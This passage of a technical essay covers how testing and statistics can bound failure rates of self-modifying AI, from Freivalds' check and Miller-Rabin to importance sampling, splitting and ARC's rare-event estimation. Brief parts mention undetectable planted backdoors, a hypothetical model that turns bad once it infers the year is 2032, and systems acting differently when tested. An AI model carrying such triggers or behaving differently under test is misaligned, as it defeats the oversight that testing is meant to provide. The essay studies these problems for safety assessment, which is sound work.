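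Each time a self-modifying system changes itself, it becomes a new version. An assessor who is sure that each version is no worse than the last can count earlier test results as evidence about the new one, but that premise is most of what the tests were supposed to establish.

#### After one failure

All these results hold only if testing produces no failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an autonomous vehicle's driving. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions and one mistake, an assessor who distinguished the two kinds of failure needed about 10^13 further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignored the distinction.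 If the assessor's stated beliefs allowed that one kind of failure might be impossible, no number of correct decisions could restore the guarantee after a single mistake.

### What the limit covers

The zero-failure bound treats the program as a black box. The tester sees whether each output is right but knows nothing about the code. The bound assumes that the test cases are i.i.d. draws from the operational distribution and that the tester recognises every failure. It assumes nothing about which inputs cause failures or how rare those inputs are.

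Better statistical methods cannot remove this limit. If a perfect program and a copy that fails on one input in ten million both run on the same million random inputs, there is about a 90% chance that all their answers will be identical, in which case no analysis of those answers could tell the programs apart.

A clean record can show much less than the zero-failure bound implies if the tests violate the bound's sampling assumptions. Daniels and Tudor argue that these assumptions are usually false for software, because programs have memory. They describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. After 65,535 correct runs, the bound would put the failure rate below about one in 22,000 at the 5% level, but the next run is certain to fail. Starting each test with the counter at a random value would fix this example, but the tester would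 have to know that the counter mattered. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a related effect when they allowed for doubt about whether tests were independent. As the clean record grew, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes might only mean that the system had been in easy conditions.

Failure-free testing can show much more when we already know something about the possible failure rates. In the mathematical problems for which Yudkowsky made an exception, the failure rate is either zero or at least 50%, so 333 clean checks are enough for an error level of 10^-100. Ordinary code usually has no such guarantee, and a fault might affect half of all inputs or only one in 10^20.

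## When can a few hundred random checks bring the error down to 10^-100?

Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for some mathematical claims, where each trial is guaranteed to have an independent chance of at least one half of exposing a false claim. A false claim of this kind passes all k trials with probability at most 2^-k, which is about 6 × 10^-101 for 333 trials.

Each trial's chance of exposing a false claim can be well below one half. If it were one in a thousand, reaching 10^-100 would take about 230,000 trials, which is still easy for a computer. But the tester has to know the minimum chance in advance, usually from a theorem. Because any failure rate above zero must be at least that minimum, ruling out rates that high rules out failure altogether.

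### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices combines every row of the first with every column of the second, which takes n^3 multiplications. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with far less work. His method was one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm, according to the lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525*.

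Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a faulty program returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The checker doesn't know the right answer, and proceeds like this:

1. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by r. The result is (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15).
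3. Multiply A by that result, which gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60), or (41, 93).
4. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51), or (41, 94).
5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4. They differ, so C is wrong.

If C were right, steps 3 and 4 would agree for every r, so the check never rejects a correct product. But it can accept a wrong one. Here, two of the four possible choices of r, (0, 0) and (1, 0), multiply the wrong entry by zero and miss it. Two mistakes can also cancel. If the bottom row of C were (44, 49), the choice (1, 1) would give the correct total of 93 and miss both mistakes. The choice (0, 0) would miss them too, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each show that C is wrong.

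A random check misses a wrong matrix product at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. *FreivaldsTrick*, a page of class notes from UC Riverside, proves this by pairing the possible choices of r. If C has a wrong entry in column j, each r is paired with the one that differs from it only in place j. Switching that place changes the discrepancy in the wrong entry's row by exactly the size of the mistake. Since the mistake isn't zero, the discrepancy can't be zero for both members of a pair. At least one of them therefore exposes the mistake, so at least half of all choices do.

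For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications and one check takes at most 3 × 10^8, so all 333 checks together take about a tenth as many as the schoolbook method. The random numbers are hard to eliminate. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) called it a longstanding challenge to remove even some of the randomness and still check a product faster than computing it, and they managed it only for products with few enough wrong entries.

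A similar check tests whether two polynomials are the same. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe a version for polynomials of degree d, which picks a random whole number from 1 to 100d and compares their values there. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so they pass one trial with probability at most 1/100 and fifty independent trials with probability at most 10^-100.

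### Testing whether a number is prime

Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and usually finds them with the Miller–Rabin test, whose randomized form Michael Rabin introduced in 1980. To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd. It picks a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, called the base, and finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n. It then squares the remainder up to s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1.

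The number 91 is 7 × 13. Here n − 1 is 2 × 45, so for each base a the test checks only the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91. With base 2 the remainder is 57, which is neither 1 nor 90, and this proves that 91 isn't prime. Base 9 fails to show this because 9^3 is 729, one more than 8 × 91, so every power of 9^3 leaves a remainder of 1, including 9^45. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 fail in this way or by leaving a remainder of 90.

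An odd composite number provably passes the Miller-Rabin primality test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. The chance that it passes k rounds with independently chosen random bases is therefore at most 4^-k, which is below 10^-100 after 167 rounds.

The probability that a number which passed is composite differs from the error level, but in this case it is also tiny. Suppose a program looks for a 300-digit prime by trying random odd numbers, of which about one in 345 is prime. By Bayes' theorem, a number that has passed 167 rounds is composite with probability at most about 10^-98. The calculation has no intermediate cases to cover, because every number the program tries is either prime or composite.

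### The checker's own coins

In both tests, the only randomness is in the checker's choices. The one half and one quarter are proportions of the possible columns r and the possible bases, respectively, for a fixed claim. The bounds therefore hold for every wrong product and every composite number, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the hardest ones to detect, provided the opponent doesn't know the random numbers.

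A checker who always used the same bases would lose this protection. The first twelve primes, from 2 to 37, are enough to detect every composite number below 2^64. But no finite list of bases detects every composite number, and an opponent who knows the list can look for a composite number that passes.

This removes Yudkowsky's objection that the test distribution would have to match real use "down to the 100th decimal place", because the checker makes no assumption about which products or numbers will turn up in practice. The coins don't have to be fair to a hundred decimal places either. If each coin in Freivalds' check landed on one side 51% of the time, a wrong product would survive a trial with probability at most 0.51, and the checker would need 342 trials instead of 333. Independence matters much more, because if a broken random number generator returns the same column 333 times, the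 checker has made only one check and its error level is one half.

### Checking a program's answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general method in the late 1980s by proposing a second, simpler program to check the first one's answers. In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh informally define such a checker as one that may call the program as often as it needs to and must, with high probability, report "correct" if the program is correct and "incorrect" if it is incorrect. The report covers only the answer being checked, so a program that is wrong on other inputs may still pass.

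Freivalds' check is a checker for any program that multiplies matrices. Modular exponentiation, the main calculation in RSA encryption, also has a fast checker, which calls the program only a fixed number of times.

A checker examines each answer before anyone uses it, so nobody has to know how often the program fails. For example, neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, and an agent that rewrote its multiplication routine could check every product, with some allowance for rounding. If each check had an error probability of 10^-100, a billion checks would have a total error probability of at most 10^-91. The agent would then know that the multiplications were right, but not that the network's decisions were good.

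For some functions, we can even use a faulty program to correct its own answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so results wrap round to 0 on reaching n. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. With n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 47, the program should return 67, then 83, then 50.

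If the three calls fail independently, all of them are right 61% of the time, compared with 85% for a single direct question. Repeating the direct question always gives the same answer, but each new u gives another chance to get the correct one. Since the correct answer comes up more than half the time, a majority vote over many choices of u will almost always be right. If n is large, about 8,600 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 10^-100.

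The repair depends on an identity that connects the answer for one input to the answers for random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to machine learning models. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious, but they make the strong assumption that the correct answers come close to certain simple kinds of function, such as linear functions and polynomials.

### Proofs that spot checks can test

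A few random checks of an ordinary proof are almost useless. If one line of a million-line proof is false, someone who reads 333 random lines will miss it 99.97% of the time, even though the whole proof may depend on it.

Writing the proof in a carefully chosen format lets random consistency checks reveal errors, as Sudan explained in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (2009). In *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, Arora, Lund and colleagues proved that a suitable format exists for every claim in the class NP, roughly those whose proofs a computer can check in reasonable time. The checker reads a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any text offered as its proof fails at least half the time.

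Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* gives a version in which the checker reads 16 bits per trial and rejects a false claim with a probability as close to one half as desired. Reaching an error of 10^-100 would take reading about 5,300 bits in total, less than 700 characters of ordinary text. But the length of the new format grows slightly faster than the cube of the original length, so a proof of a million bits would expand to more than 10^18 bits.

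Someone also has to find the proof before anyone can rewrite it. For a modification to an AI's code, this means stating formally what the code should do and proving that it does. Spot checks would reduce the computation needed to verify the proof, but they wouldn't make the proof easier to find.

Each of these tests relies on a different reason why a false claim can't hide:

| Claim | Chance that a false claim survives a trial | Trials for 10^-100 | Why a false claim can't hide |
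|---|---|---|---|
| C is the product of A and B | at most 1/2 | 333 | Changing one place in r changes the discrepancy by the size of the mistake |
| Two polynomials of degree d are equal | at most 1/100 | 50 | Different polynomials agree at no more than d points |
| n is prime | at most 1/4 | 167 | Few bases behave for a composite number as all bases must for a prime |
| A theorem has a proof | at most 1/2 | 333 | The format spreads every error through the text |

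### Averages are cheap too

An average needs no such theorem about the object under test. Suppose that a system receives a score between 0 and 1 on each task, and a tester wants to know its mean score. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers n i.i.d. tasks. The probability that the sample average is off by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

To estimate the mean to within 0.01 at an error level of 10^-100, a tester needs about 1.15 million tasks. At an error level of 5%, the tester needs about 18,000, so the far stricter standard requires only 63 times as many tasks.

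The commenter's claim about two means that differ by at most 0.01 was therefore correct. A difference between two scores can lie between −1 and 1, and this wider range quadruples the number of samples needed, to about 4.6 million pairs. A developer can collect that many if the program runs fast.

Greater precision, however, requires many more tasks, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/t². To estimate a mean to within 10^-11 at an error level of 5%, a tester would need about 2 × 10^22 tasks.

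The inequality works because each score has a limited range, so no single task can move the average very far. For the same reason, rare disasters barely change the average. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on every task except one in a million, where it does something catastrophic and scores 0. These catastrophes lower its mean by less than one millionth. The developer could count a catastrophe as, say, a million times worse than an ordinary wrong answer, but that would make the range of scores a million times wider, and the same precision would then require 10^12 times as many samples.

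### A p-value of 10^-427

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a self-modifying system. The title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical test.

They first trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, to sort ImageNet-100 pictures into 100 categories. After 90 passes through the training images, they made three copies and trained each for another 20 passes. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, stayed at 0.1 for one copy and was lowered to 0.03 and 0.01 for the other two. The copy at 0.01 did best on a separate set of development images, where its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 76.3%.

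Wu and colleagues couldn't use that figure to decide whether to adopt the copy, because the copy had been chosen using the same images. They therefore fixed the candidate, the number of samples and an error level of 2.5% before drawing 25,000 images at random from another pool of 49,968. The draws were independent and could repeat an image. Both the old and the new model classified every image drawn.

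The new model was right and the old one wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954. On the rest, both were right or both were wrong. If the new model were no better than the old one on the pool, each of the 4,895 disagreements would favour it with a probability of at most one half. The chance of a result at least this good would then be at most the chance of 3,941 or more heads in 4,895 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2 × 10^-427. This is the test's p-value. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounded it to zero, so the researchers recalculated it with higher precision. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no use of the many ties, gives only about 3 × 10^-78 for the same data. Running both models on the 25,000 draws took 31 seconds on one graphics card.

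The system adopted the new model and trained three more copies from it, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. The best of these gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images. On 25,000 fresh draws from the pool, it was right where the current model was wrong 401 times and wrong where the current model was right 405 times, so the system kept the current model.

The first result would have passed at any error level down to 2 × 10^-427, far below the 10^-100 of the 2013 debate. It certifies that the new model has a higher average accuracy than the old one on those 49,968 images, but not on any other photographs. As in Freivalds' check, the tester supplies all the randomness, here by drawing at random from a fixed pool. Because the pool is finite, the researchers could have run both models on all of it in about a minute and learned the answer with no sampling error.

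The p-value also doesn't measure how often the new model fails. The model was wrong on about 23% of a further 12,804 images kept back until the end. The modification also turned a right answer into a wrong one on one draw in 26, which accounts for the 954 losses.

The test could easily have missed a much rarer fault. If one image in the pool triggered a disaster, 25,000 draws would miss it about 61% of the time. If a draw did find it, the test would record one more loss, and 955 losses against 3,941 wins would still be overwhelming evidence of a higher average. Wu and colleagues write that their guarantee does not bound such catastrophic losses. Yudkowsky originally raised this complaint about average scores in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

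### The missing theorem

To get 10^-100 from a few hundred checks of a modification, a developer would need a theorem like one guaranteeing that at least half of all random tests will expose a harmful modification. No such theorem holds for code in general. The 32-bit n + 1 routine, for example, fails on only one input in 4.3 billion. A programmer can confine a fault to a single input with one "if" statement, whereas the algebra of matrices makes a wrong entry show up for half of all columns.

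The tester would also need a way to recognise harm. Freivalds' check ends by comparing two columns of numbers that must be equal. Nobody has a comparable equation for code that affects how a system interprets its goals.

Matrix products and prime numbers support the commenter's view that statistics, like proof, can use mathematical structure. But in each case, testers could use that structure only after someone had proved a theorem about it. The theorem guaranteed that one random trial would miss an error with probability at most one half, so a few hundred independent trials could reduce that probability to 10^-100. A developer who chose testing to avoid proofs would still need a proof, although a single theorem could cover every later modification of the same type.

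Choosing the tests more cleverly won't always help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain deliberately hidden faults that no feasible amount of testing will find. However, Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot stop a defender with enough examples from working out what triggers the fault. A theorem that exposed every harmful modification would therefore have to apply to a restricted kind of code, written like a checkable proof so that any fault spreads through it.

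## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated in other ways?

The zero-failure bound applies when testers draw cases from the operational distribution, where failures are rare. Testers can also draw cases from another distribution, where failures are common, and then correct for the difference. Statistical physicists developed such methods for simulations, and since 2024 several groups have tried them on language models.

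### Importance sampling

Suppose a machine fails whenever some measurement exceeds 6, and the measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure rate is then 9.9 × 10^-10. Random sampling would produce about one failure per billion draws, so estimating the rate with a typical error of 5% would take about 400 billion draws.

Importance sampling gets the same precision from about 2,750 draws:

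1. Draw each measurement x from a bell curve of the same width centred on 6. About half the draws are now failures.
2. Give each failure a weight equal to its likelihood under the original curve divided by its likelihood under the shifted one. Here the weight is e^(18 − 6x), which is 1.5 × 10^-8 for a draw of 6 and 3.8 × 10^-11 for a draw of 7. Draws below 6 count as zero.
3. Average over all the draws.

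The weights exactly cancel the oversampling, so the average is correct in expectation. The number of draws needed hardly grows as failures get rarer. If the machine failed only above 21.3, its failure rate would be about 10^-100, and about 10,000 draws from a curve centred there would estimate it to within about 5%. Yudkowsky asked in 2013 how anyone could get such a figure without trying 10^100 examples. This method is one way, but the tester has to know the formula for the distribution and where the failures begin.

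Now suppose the machine also fails below −5, and nobody knows this. The true failure rate is 2.9 × 10^-7, but the tester still reports about 10^-9, which is nearly 300 times too low. The tester can't detect the error from the draws, because each has only about a 2 × 10^-28 chance of landing below −5. The method is still correct on average, because a draw below −5, which no tester will ever see, would carry a weight of at least 7 × 10^20 and make up for all the times it was missing.

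*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a chat model answers a given harmful request. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words at random and responded to each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

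The researchers needed a version of each model that was more willing to comply but otherwise similar. They found a direction in the network's internal activations that separates safe from unsafe examples, and shifted the activations along it while the model wrote. A language model assigns an exact probability to everything it writes, so they could calculate each answer's weight. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4.

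They also reported much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for the model Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. They had only 10,000 plain samples to compare it with, too few to confirm a figure that small. When they reworded the question, the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10^-3, 300 million times higher. For another model, the original wording scored zero and a rewording scored 14%. An accurate estimate for one question may therefore be of very little use in estimating the rate for the next.

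### Multilevel splitting

A tester who doesn't know where to centre the new distribution can approach the failures in stages. In the first example, the tester draws 1,000 measurements from the original curve and keeps the highest 100, which will be above about 1.28. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy at random, using a rule that preserves the shape of the curve and rejects any move below 1.28. This gives 1,000 typical measurements from above 1.28, and the highest 100 of those will be above about 2.33.

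After nine rounds the threshold reaches 6. Each round kept one measurement in ten, so the estimated probability is 0.1 multiplied by itself nine times, or 10^-9. In general, if L1, L2 and so on are rising thresholds, the chance of passing the last one is

P(above L1) × P(above L2, given above L1) × P(above L3, given above L2) × …

With 1,000 measurements per round, the typical error is about 30% at best. Estimating a probability of 10^-100 would take about a hundred rounds, with more measurements in each to keep the same precision.

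*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting, which others had used on image classifiers in 2019, to small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a particular word, or piece of a word, became the model's top choice for what comes next. The thresholds measured how far that word was behind the top choice. Text can't be changed by small amounts, so the researchers changed the network's internal activations instead.

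The probabilities they estimated ranged from 10^-5 down to 10^-9. They checked these estimates against an earlier count over 4.3 billion random inputs, but even that included only about four cases of the rarest events. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds". They had to approximate the distribution of activations with a standard formula, and some activations reached by splitting may not correspond to any possible text.

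In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a version that needs no access to a model's internals. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers, and also tested the open models for endless repetition. They could make an estimate with as few as 200 queries. But they generated the prompts with a formula that turns random numbers into strings of word pieces, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

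Length is a good guide because an answer becomes too long before it becomes much too long. Many software faults have no such intermediate stage. The 32-bit n + 1 routine is right for every number below the largest, so no input nearly fails, and splitting has nothing to guide it. An engineer who knows how the machine stores numbers could put half of all test draws on the largest one, give each of those draws a weight of two in 4.3 billion, and estimate the failure rate after a few dozen draws, but would still miss a second fault on some other number.

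### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a rare failure without first finding one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a precise distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to appear in a sample.

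They designed the experimental task that Parulekar and Liu later reused. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. For each distribution and model, they picked 256 target words with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling almost never produces the target word even once.

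Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling. One made individual input words more likely if they tended to raise the target's score. The other moved from one whole input to another, favouring those with a high score, so it could account for combinations of words.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler one assumed that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, which can be counted quickly with a sorting trick. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

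Both kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every word, which is roughly equivalent to plain sampling here.

That ranking depends on how one scores the methods. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own splitting method did best, or tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they might be for a catastrophe, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because of its bias toward overestimates.

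ARC had reasons to prefer reading the model's internals even when importance sampling performed better. One is that importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability, 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

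In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could forge news articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. Someone examining the network's internals might find three components that each check one detail, and see that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. That person could estimate how often all three are active together without producing a convincing forgery. Developers could also train the model to lower this estimate, whereas importance sampling only lets them train on failures it has already found.

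### Not assuming that the unseen resembles the seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, applies this rule even to parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, the rule forbids inferring that they generally are.

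The account illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, a sampler estimates the average as 0.06. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores average out to zero and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It therefore adds up the 1,000 known scores to get 60, expects the rest to cancel out, and estimates the average as 60 divided by 2^30, or about 0.00000006.

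This estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is false. ARC holds that there would then be some structural reason, which someone could identify and feed into the estimator. The rule is meant for models that training may have shaped to look good on tests. ARC does allow sampling to learn what users ask, because users' questions have not been optimised to deceive anyone.

ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, provided it is given information about any hidden structure. The strongest evidence so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Its algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the means and covariances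 of the activations and some measures of how far they depart from a bell curve, without running any input through the network.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and with the same amount of computation, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their estimates had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10^-6, and they outperformed every other method tried for probabilities down to nearly 2 × 10^-8.

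The algorithm provably beats sampling in wide enough networks, but the theorem covers only the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular network. Training also creates structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms, partly because cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so that nobody can understand how it works. An ARC researcher admits that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

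### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assumed that the worst unseen cases continue the pattern of the worst seen ones, which ARC's rule forbids. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond badly, even if it hadn't yet done so. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and kept the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score is a level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is a level that about one in 100 reaches. They plotted the scores against the logarithms of these fractions, fitted a straight line, and extended it to estimate the score that one query in 100,000 would reach.

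The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under this theory, the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel shape, gives a straight line on such a plot.

In the main test, a language model wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a particular harmful answer. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, although 72% were within a factor of ten. About a third were too low. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

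Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic. The forecast of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that the tail may not be straight, and that a small test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of input.

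No forecaster can correct for this if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones, so the researchers changed the models instead. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small set and a large one, used the small set to forecast the worst risk scores in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become easier to forecast by becoming reliably dangerous, so they allowed only changes that lowered risk scores. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3.

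Jones and colleagues tested the line over at most three powers of ten, but forecasts for a self-modifying system would have to extend it over eight, from 1,000 tests to one failure in 10^11 uses.

### From an estimate to a bound

A developer needs an upper bound with a known error level to use any of these numbers in a risk budget. Importance sampling and an ideal form of splitting give estimates that are correct on average, but that doesn't provide such a bound. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is correct on average and can't be negative will be more than ten times too high at most one time in ten. There is no such limit on how often it will be ten times too low, so being correct on average doesn't prevent an estimate from making the code look much safer than it is.

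Importance sampling can give a true bound if the weights have a known maximum. The tester can ensure this by taking half the draws from the original distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2. The tester would then have some chance of noticing the failures below −5. But only half the draws can find a fault that nobody anticipated, so 3,000 draws could miss such a fault even if it occurs with a probability of 0.2%. For these faults, the bound is the same as the zero-failure bound with half as many tests.

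A much lower bound requires a proof about where failures can occur. Suppose someone proves that a new routine can fail only on a certain set of inputs, which make up a billionth of its operational distribution. The tester can then draw inputs from that set alone. After 299 clean tests, the failure rate within the set is below 1% at an error level of 5%. The overall failure rate is therefore below 10^-11, and nine of those eleven powers of ten come from the proof. About 23,000 clean tests would support the same bound at an error level of 10^-100.

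Splitting gives no comparable bound in practice, because a tester usually can't tell whether the random moves have explored every part of each level. ARC's theorem bounds the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error of a trained one. Extrapolation from extremes assumes a shape for the tail where there are no data to check it.

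## What if the tests are not independent, or differ from real use?

The zero-failure bound and Hoeffding's inequality, in their usual forms, assume that test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as real use. If the test cases differ from real use, the system may fail more often than the tests suggest. If the cases depend on each other, the resulting bounds may be wrong more often than their stated error level. Self-modification can cause both problems, because a system's changes affect the situations it meets, and it often chooses those changes based on earlier test scores.

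### Tests from the wrong distribution

Let F be the set of situations in which a system fails. Its probability is Q(F) in the tests and P(F) in real use. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of situations. Since F is one such set,

P(F) ≤ Q(F) + total variation distance.

The 32-bit n + 1 routine, which fails only on the largest number, comes very close to this limit. If all numbers are equally likely in the tests but one in a hundred real inputs is the largest number, the total variation distance and the failure rate in use are both about 0.01.

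By this bound, to claim that a system fails in use with probability at most 10^-100, a developer needs the distance between the test and real-use distributions to be at most 10^-100. This is Yudkowsky's condition that the distributions agree "down to the 100th decimal place". Nobody could confirm such agreement by sampling, because ruling out a difference of 10^-100 would take about 10^100 recorded real situations, the same impossible number as before.

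The bound covers every possible fault, so it can be far too pessimistic about a particular one. Suppose a routine will process random 1,000-bit keys, and a tester generates the test keys with a program that starts from a random 64-bit seed. The program can produce at most 2 × 10^19 of the roughly 10^301 possible keys. The total variation distance is therefore almost 1, and the bound would allow the routine to pass every test and still fail on practically every real key. Few engineers would worry about this, because the routine would have to work on the keys this program can generate and fail on nearly all others. Their judgement depends on how faults arise, though, and would be wrong if someone who knew the generator had written the routine to pass.

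### Covering every kind of situation

The distributions can differ much more if the tests include every kind of situation often enough. Suppose no situation is more than M times as likely in real use as in the tests. Each failing situation then contributes at most M times as much to P(F) as to Q(F), so

P(F) ≤ M × Q(F).

For example, suppose that 90% of test cases are easy and 10% are hard, that real use is half easy and half hard, and that each kind has the same mix of cases in tests and in use. Hard cases are five times as common in use as in the tests, so M is 5. The total variation distance is 0.4. If the system's failure rate in the tests is 10^-11, the earlier bound shows only that its failure rate in use is at most about 40%, while the new bound shows that it is at most 5 × 10^-11.

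The same two distributions would also support a claimed failure rate of 10^-100, if someone could show a rate of 2 × 10^-101 in the tests. Their probabilities differ in the first decimal place, so Yudkowsky's condition was stricter than necessary. But the ratio has to stay below M even for situations so rare that nobody has seen one. In the n + 1 example, M is about 43 million, because the largest number is that much more common in use than in the tests. A tester who thought of this could use the largest number in one test in a thousand, which would reduce M to about 10. If real use includes a situation that the tests leave out completely, M is infinite.

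Developers can rarely be sure that they have thought of everything. Suppose the ratio is at most M except in some unforeseen situations, which make up a fraction r of real use. Then

P(F) ≤ M × Q(F) + r.

If the tests leave out a kind of situation that makes up one in a million real cases, no number of tests can bring this bound below one in a million. An attacker who finds a single failing input can make r much larger by sending it repeatedly. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and then good test results might not carry over to real use at all.

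### Each version meets different situations

An agent that gives itself a tool for making payments will start to encounter invoices and declined cards. If it becomes better at programming, its users will give it harder programming tasks. Even a small edit to its planning routine can lead it into situations that the old version avoided.

These shifts can compound. If each modification makes some situation 1% more likely, that situation could be 21,000 times as likely after 1,000 modifications as it was in the original tests. To keep M below 10 over a billion modifications, the ratio must grow by no more than about two billionths each time.

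A developer would therefore have to keep updating the tests. But a gate has to accept or reject the new version before anyone has used it, when there is no record of the situations it will be used in. The developer can simulate those situations, but then has to justify trusting the simulation. Releasing the new version to a few users first avoids simulation, but any failures will affect those users.

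### Correlated tests

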